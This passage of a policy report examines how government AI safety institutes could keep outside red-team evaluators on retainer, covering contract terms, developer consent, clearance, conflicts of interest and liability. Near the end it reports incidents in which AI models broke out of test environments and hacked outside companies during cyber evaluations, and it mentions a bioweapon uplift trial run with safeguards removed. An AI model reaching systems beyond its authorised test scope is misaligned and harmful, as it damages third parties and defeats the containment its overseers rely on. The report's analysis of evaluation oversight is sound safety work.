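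The Reserve also spreads its idle time over many users. In an ordinary month, one country may need help while the others do not, so a shared pool can be smaller than the total they would each need alone. AI institutes would gain less from sharing a team, because a major release is likely to interest all of them on the same day and the team could not serve London and Washington at once.

The other main difference is access. An organisation under attack wants responders inside its network as soon as possible, but a developer preparing a launch has less to gain from outside testers and may refuse them. A government could therefore pay a retainer for specialists who have no model to test, a risk that neither FEMA nor ENISA normally has to price.

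### Terms that would make a retainer work

The contract should set one deadline for confirming the team and another for starting work. The supplier might have until the end of the day to name the team and until the second working morning to have it ready. The second deadline should move if the developer is late in providing accounts, since the supplier can't control that. If the supplier is late for reasons within its control, it should lose its availability fee for the days it missed and perhaps for some earlier days, when it may not have been holding the team as promised.

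Fire contracts again provide a model. The U.S. Forest Service's contract with Bridger Aerospace, *Exclusive Use Light Fixed Wing ATGS Aircraft Services*, has one section on rates for daily availability and flight and another on pilots' qualifications. An AI institute could likewise set a standby rate and a working rate, and specify the lead specialists and the qualifications of any replacements.

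The buyer needs some protection against the supplier's other customers taking up named staff's time. The contract could require the supplier to report when a named person takes on work for a developer, and to offer a substitute if that work would make them unavailable. It should also require the supplier to disclose whether the person is being paid by the company whose model is about to be tested. A ban on all work for developers would probably leave nobody to hire, because the field is so small.

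A cancellation fee should cover the supplier's loss without paying the supplier twice. At the 40 per cent rate, the institute already pays £500 for an idle day, so the supplier loses at most £750 a day when an exercise is cancelled. The maximum fee for a full 60-day exercise is therefore £45,000. The fee could fall by half with a week's notice and to nothing with three weeks' notice. A postponement should cost less than a cancellation if the supplier can move the same people to the new date.

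The institute also has to name the officials who can request work, with deputies. Agencies have been tempted to skip this step when they need to move quickly. The US Department of Agriculture inspector general's *Audit of Forest Service's Next Generation and Legacy Airtanker Contract Awards* (2023) found that dispatchers without legal authority had been placing orders for on-call air tankers under basic ordering agreements, when the designated contracting officer should have placed them. An AI researcher who emails a retained team on a Saturday to request work could make the same mistake, so the institute needs an authorised official on call as well.

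The best chance to bring the cost down is to use the retained specialists' idle time. They could write new questions, update old tests, or rehearse a red-team exercise on a model already on the market. According to FedScoop, Scale's chemistry test for the American centre has 600 questions, which experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked, and Scale has run it on about 30 models. If writing and checking a question took half a day, the specialists could produce 240 questions in the 120 idle days of a year with two exercises.

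The institute would pay the full rate for this work, so its total bill would rise from £210,000 to £300,000. But if it would have bought the questions anyway, it would pay nothing extra for readiness. The saving disappears if officials invent tasks to keep the team occupied. The contract therefore needs to list useful work, divided into pieces that the team can drop within a day when a model arrives.

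Someone at the institute has to keep that list and check the results. The American centre may struggle to do this because it has lost staff and has no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. UK AISI has a larger staff and is better placed to try a retainer first. It could retain one biology team for a year and record how often it called on them, how quickly they started, and what they built while waiting.

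## Letting a contractor test an unreleased model

A signed order binds the institute and the evaluator but not the developer, which controls the model and can refuse the evaluator access. Even a retained team that is available immediately can't start until the developer agrees and the institute has dealt with security, liability and conflicts of interest. An institute can settle most of this months ahead, but the public documents of the British, American and European bodies contain very little about how to do so.

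### What has to be in place besides the order

| Requirement | What the institute can settle in advance | What remains when a model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's consent to outside testers | A list of acceptable firms and a deadline for objections | Confirmation for this model |
| Confidentiality | Terms signed by the developer, institute and evaluator | Signatures from any substitute staff |
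| Vetting or clearance | Checks on named specialists and their deputies | Nothing, if the checks are current |
| Premises and accounts | An inspected room, approved computers and a trial login | Accounts for this model |
| Insurance and liability | Cover, caps and a duty to report incidents | A check that this test falls within the cover |
| Dangerous findings | Who may see them, where they stay and who hears first | A decision on each finding |
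| Conflicts of interest | A register of each evaluator's clients | A check against this developer |

In the assumed 15-day window, a draw-down request leaves ten working days for testing. If the developer takes five days to consider the evaluator, only five remain. A specialist who needs a new security clearance will probably miss the window, since vetting usually takes weeks. The institute can start these checks before placing an order, so it can propose the evaluator as soon as a developer gives notice of a model.

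### Whether developers have agreed to contractors

The agreements under which developers give models to CAISI or UK AISI do not appear to have been published, so the announcements are the best available guide. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic set out how the U.S. institute itself would receive major new models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the May 2026 agreements admit evaluators from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts. CAISI would be unwise to assume that the 2026 agreements also cover private firms.

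An institute may want to keep some tests in-house because they require very sensitive knowledge. The UK institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues for this reason. UK AISI has since hired outside specialists in chemistry, biology and hacking, so it evidently doesn't bar contractors from those fields entirely. But it could still keep them away from the most sensitive questions or the least protected models.

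Three public cases come close to showing a contractor at work on an unreleased model for an institute, and none of them settles the matter:

- In October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how UK AISI and CAISI had tested their safeguards with deep access to their systems. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, attributes the work to government red-teaming.
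- Pattern Labs' 2024 contract with UK AISI was for attacks on advanced models, but the models it named were already public. They included Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, according to PublicTechnology.
- NIST has committed about $331,800 to SecureBio under its chemistry and biology agreement, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. NIST has therefore probably ordered work from at least one of the five suppliers, but the sum alone doesn't show whether SecureBio built tests or ran them.

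An institute may have let a contractor test an unreleased model without announcing it, since both the institute and the developer would have reasons to keep it private.

Developers let contractors use sensitive versions of their models when they hire the contractors themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The participants came from two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, which holds one of NIST's five agreements, graded the plans. Anthropic was evidently willing to rely on outsiders it had chosen and could supervise, but it might be less willing to accept a team a government had chosen.

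In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. It was exposed for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took the model or reached customer data, and Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. A developer that has been through this will still want to know who holds each account, what the account permits and who monitors the logs.

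An institute should therefore ask for the developer's consent to outside evaluators when it negotiates its access agreement. The agreement could list acceptable evaluators and give the developer two working days to object to one, with written reasons. The developer could still withhold the model, but the institute would learn of a refusal before the testing window closed, and the developer would find it harder to reject an evaluator merely because its last report was critical.

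If the developer still refuses, the contractor can do part of the work without access to the model. In its *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025), NIST asked about suppliers that could analyse records of AI agents' actions, using government-provided data. Under that arrangement, CAISI's staff could run the model and pass the records to specialists, but CAISI would still need the developer's permission to share confidential output.

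This works less well for a biology red-team, because the specialists choose each question based on the last answer. If institute staff had to type the questions and send back the replies, the team would make fewer attempts each day. Seconding the specialists to the institute would avoid that delay, if the developer accepted them as institute staff.

### Security conditions in the notices

DSIT's 2025 proposal for a UK framework was the most specific about security. Suppliers would have had to hold Cyber Essentials certification, as they must under RM6200, and to handle material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. OFFICIAL is the lowest of the UK's three security classifications, and SENSITIVE marks information within it that needs extra care. DSIT also planned to release a "Security Requirement and Plan" schedule with the invitation to tender.

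These conditions are a sensible minimum for documents, but probably not enough for an unreleased model. Cyber Essentials covers ordinary protections such as software updates and access controls. A developer might also want a locked room, dedicated computers and a record of every session. The notice did not specify staff vetting, though the later schedule could have done so.

RM6200 contracts can carry similar markings. One order form that the UK government published is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and has standard schedules on insurance and commercially sensitive information. The second schedule identifies only the supplier's trade secrets, so an institute using the form for a model test would have to make sure that other terms protected the developer's.

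NIST's notices contain even less. Its call for chemistry and biology evaluators has no conditions on clearance, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, although NIST put the detailed terms in separate attachments. Its March 2025 notice on AI research skills and its September notice on datasets have none either. In March NIST did ask for staff with three to five years' experience in AI and for previous work assessing advanced models. The conditions may be missing because all three notices were mainly about building tests, but a supplier reading them would not learn what it needed to use an unreleased model.

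The European Commission also left vetting and confidentiality terms out of its tender notice, though these normally appear in the full tender specifications. The AI Act requires anyone involved in applying it to maintain confidentiality, so an AI Office contractor could not legally disclose a developer's secrets even if its contract had no confidentiality clause.

Clearance is the hardest requirement to meet at the last minute. In the UK, a specialist can apply only through a sponsor, usually the government body that wants the work or a company already approved to hold sensitive contracts. UK AISI would also need to settle which department acts as sponsor, because DSIT signed the contracts described earlier but the institute's GOV.UK page now places it in the Cabinet Office.

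In the US, a company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information, and its staff need personal clearances. Companies and individuals both need a sponsor to apply. A large research contractor such as Battelle is more likely to have both kinds of clearance than a small non-profit. Requiring clearance for every test would therefore shrink the list of eligible contractors, so CAISI should require it only for tests that need classified material.

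### Access levels and dangerous findings

The amount of security should depend partly on how much of the model the tester can see. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, proposes shared terms for these levels of access. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's answers, while one with white-box access can also see its internal workings. Grey-box access falls between the two. RUSI also recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

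A biology red-team can often work with black-box access, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the model's weights. An institute will probably get consent faster if it asks only for the access the test requires. But a version without safeguards can give dangerous biological help even through an ordinary chat window, so the institute still has to control who uses it and where the answers go.

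Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for trust. In March 2026, CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit, began developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards. If such methods let an evaluator keep its questions private and a developer keep its model private, they would have less to negotiate. An institute can't plan a test around these methods until they have worked in a similar test.

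Ordinary confidentiality terms do not cover everything a biology red team might find. A specialist who gets a model to give useful help with a toxin needs to know at once whether she may save the answer, which colleague may check it and whom to call. If the institute gives the finding a higher classification, she may lose the right to keep her own notes. The institute should settle these points in the test protocol and name a cleared reviewer who can take over the finding.

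The protocol must also give the developer enough information to fix the problem. An institute that withheld the finding for a month would protect the information but lose the chance to affect the release. One workable rule would be to tell a named person at the developer the same day, restrict the exact answer to people who need it, and wait until after the release to decide whether to publish.

### Evaluators who also work for developers

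The specialists a government wants are often the ones developers already hire. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic uses to track its models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Claude's performance on that test rose from well below expert level to comfortably above it within a year. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science jointly developed long biology tasks that Anthropic used to assess Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations.

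All three hold chemistry and biology agreements with NIST. If CAISI excluded every firm that had worked for the developer of the model being tested, at most two of its five suppliers, Battelle and Frontier Design Group, could test an Anthropic model. CAISI would lose SecureBio for the kind of test it set up the agreements to cover.

In the United States, the codified FAR requires contracting officers to look for organisational conflicts of interest as early as possible and to avoid, neutralise or reduce any significant one before awarding a contract, so a conflict doesn't automatically exclude a contractor. The rules cover any company or non-profit contractor whose other work might impair its objectivity or give it an unfair competitive advantage. An agency head, or a senior official acting for them, can waive a rule in writing if applying it would not serve the government's interest.

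Both kinds of conflict could arise in AI testing. An evaluator that hopes for more work from Anthropic has a reason to judge Anthropic's model leniently. What it learns about a developer's unreleased model could also be valuable to other clients that compete with that developer.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 deals mostly with conflicts of interest among people who influence a public buyer's purchasing decisions. The buyer must take all reasonable steps to identify these conflicts, keep them under review, and prepare a conflicts assessment before publishing a tender. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that the buyer can't remove, the buyer must exclude that supplier. The 2015 regulations, which still apply to RM6200, also focus on people involved in running the purchase.

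The Act would clearly cover an official with shares in an evaluator, but it might not cover an evaluator paid by the developer whose model it is testing, since that evaluator has no influence over which supplier the institute chooses. UK AISI therefore can't rely on the Act to keep its testers impartial, and has to include in the contract a duty for them to disclose conflicts and a right to reject people for a particular test.

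The AI Act has the strictest wording. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the provider under investigation. On a literal reading, SecureBio's work with Anthropic could prevent the Commission from appointing it to evaluate a Google model. A contractor that only helps the AI Office's own staff might be treated differently, but the tender notice doesn't address this. The AI Office should get an answer from its lawyers before it needs a biology team.

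Another reason for the Commission to care about its contractors' clients is that the people who write its private tests could accidentally reveal the questions to a developer they also advise.

The argument for excluding every contractor with ties to the developer is that paperwork cannot remove a financial incentive. Ministers and the public would find a report easier to believe if it came from a firm without such ties. A strict rule might also create demand for evaluators that work only for governments. But the institutes' current budgets could hardly support many such firms, and specialists get much of their experience with advanced models from developers' tests. Excluding everyone with that experience now could leave an institute with independent testers who don't know enough to spot dangers.

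Disclosure is the least burdensome alternative. An evaluator could report every developer that had paid it in the past two years, with the approximate share of its income, and update the list each month. The institute could then judge whether the connection mattered, since a firm that earned 2 per cent of its income from a developer has much less to lose than one that earned half.

Separate teams offer more protection, but small organisations may not have enough people. An evaluator with six virologists couldn't assign four to the government's exercise and four to its commercial clients. Even with eight, the two teams would probably share a director who cares about both contracts.

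A conflict check for each order is the most useful safeguard, because it lets the institute treat people differently according to how involved they were. The institute could bar people who built or tested the model's safeguards, but allow colleagues who once wrote a general biology test for the same developer. In a borderline case, it could have an independent specialist repeat a tenth of the attempts and read the records. With an up-to-date register, an official could decide within an hour on the first morning.

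A developer is likely to approve an evaluator it already employs more quickly than one it doesn't know. The team that can be approved fastest may therefore have the strongest reason to please the developer, and an institute that cares only about speed will tend to choose such teams. For each major developer, the institute should get advance approval for at least one evaluator with no commercial tie to that developer, even if that evaluator takes longer to prepare.

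### The Irregular incidents

In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, its outside testing company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran (Reuters, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches linked to Irregular.

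UK AISI hired Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, for red-teaming research in 2024. Irregular calls itself a partner to the UK government in assessing models' cyber skills in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. The reported incidents took place in tests for developers and do not show that anything went wrong in Irregular's work for UK AISI.

Irregular said that the same problem with its test environment caused the incidents and that it had fixed all known issues. The companies' accounts of responsibility differ slightly. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta attributed the error to Irregular, while Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and its evaluation partner. Neither statement is a legal finding of fault, but Anthropic's account points to a gap that a contract can close by naming a person to check,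 before each run, that the test environment is isolated from outside systems.

One firm's mistake affected four developers because they all used that firm. Institutes could have the same problem if they shared an evaluator or copied its test environment. They would also face a shortage of evaluators afterwards, since they might all suspend the firm at the same time while they investigated. An institute needs a second approved cyber evaluator with its own environment, and a rule that allows the institute to suspend one test setup without ending the contract.

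Approval of a company also goes out of date. When UK AISI hired Pattern Labs, the firm was still keeping a low profile, and PublicTechnology described it as based in the US. By 2026 it had a new name, $80 million from investors and work for several leading developers. Griffin and Metz said it was based in Tel Aviv. A security and conflict check from 2024 would not have covered most of this. An institute should renew its checks at least once a year and approve the people and the test environment as well as the company.

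Prompt reporting matters as much as prevention. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that Irregular told the developers about the May incidents in late July, at least seven weeks after they happened. It is unclear when Irregular first knew about them. With a 19-day access window, a report that late would arrive long after the institute had finished its work. The contract should require continuous monitoring during a test and a call to the institute and developer within hours of any suspected breach.

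The contract should also settle who pays for any damage. If an evaluator's liability is capped at the £200,000 price of the exercise and the damage comes to £2 million, someone has to cover the other £1.8 million. The institute, evaluator and developer can agree how to divide it, but their agreement doesn't stop the injured company from suing any of them.

Governments can't easily promise to cover every loss from a test. The Antideficiency Act generally prevents a US agency from accepting an open-ended liability, and a British department may need Treasury approval for a large indemnity. Small evaluators may not find affordable insurance for harm caused by an AI model. The institute should therefore agree a cap on liability, check that the insurer covers this kind of test, and ask the developer to bear losses caused by faults in systems it controls. A biology test in which red-teamers only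 talk to the model is easier to insure than a cyber test, but the insurer will need to know whether the model can use outside tools.
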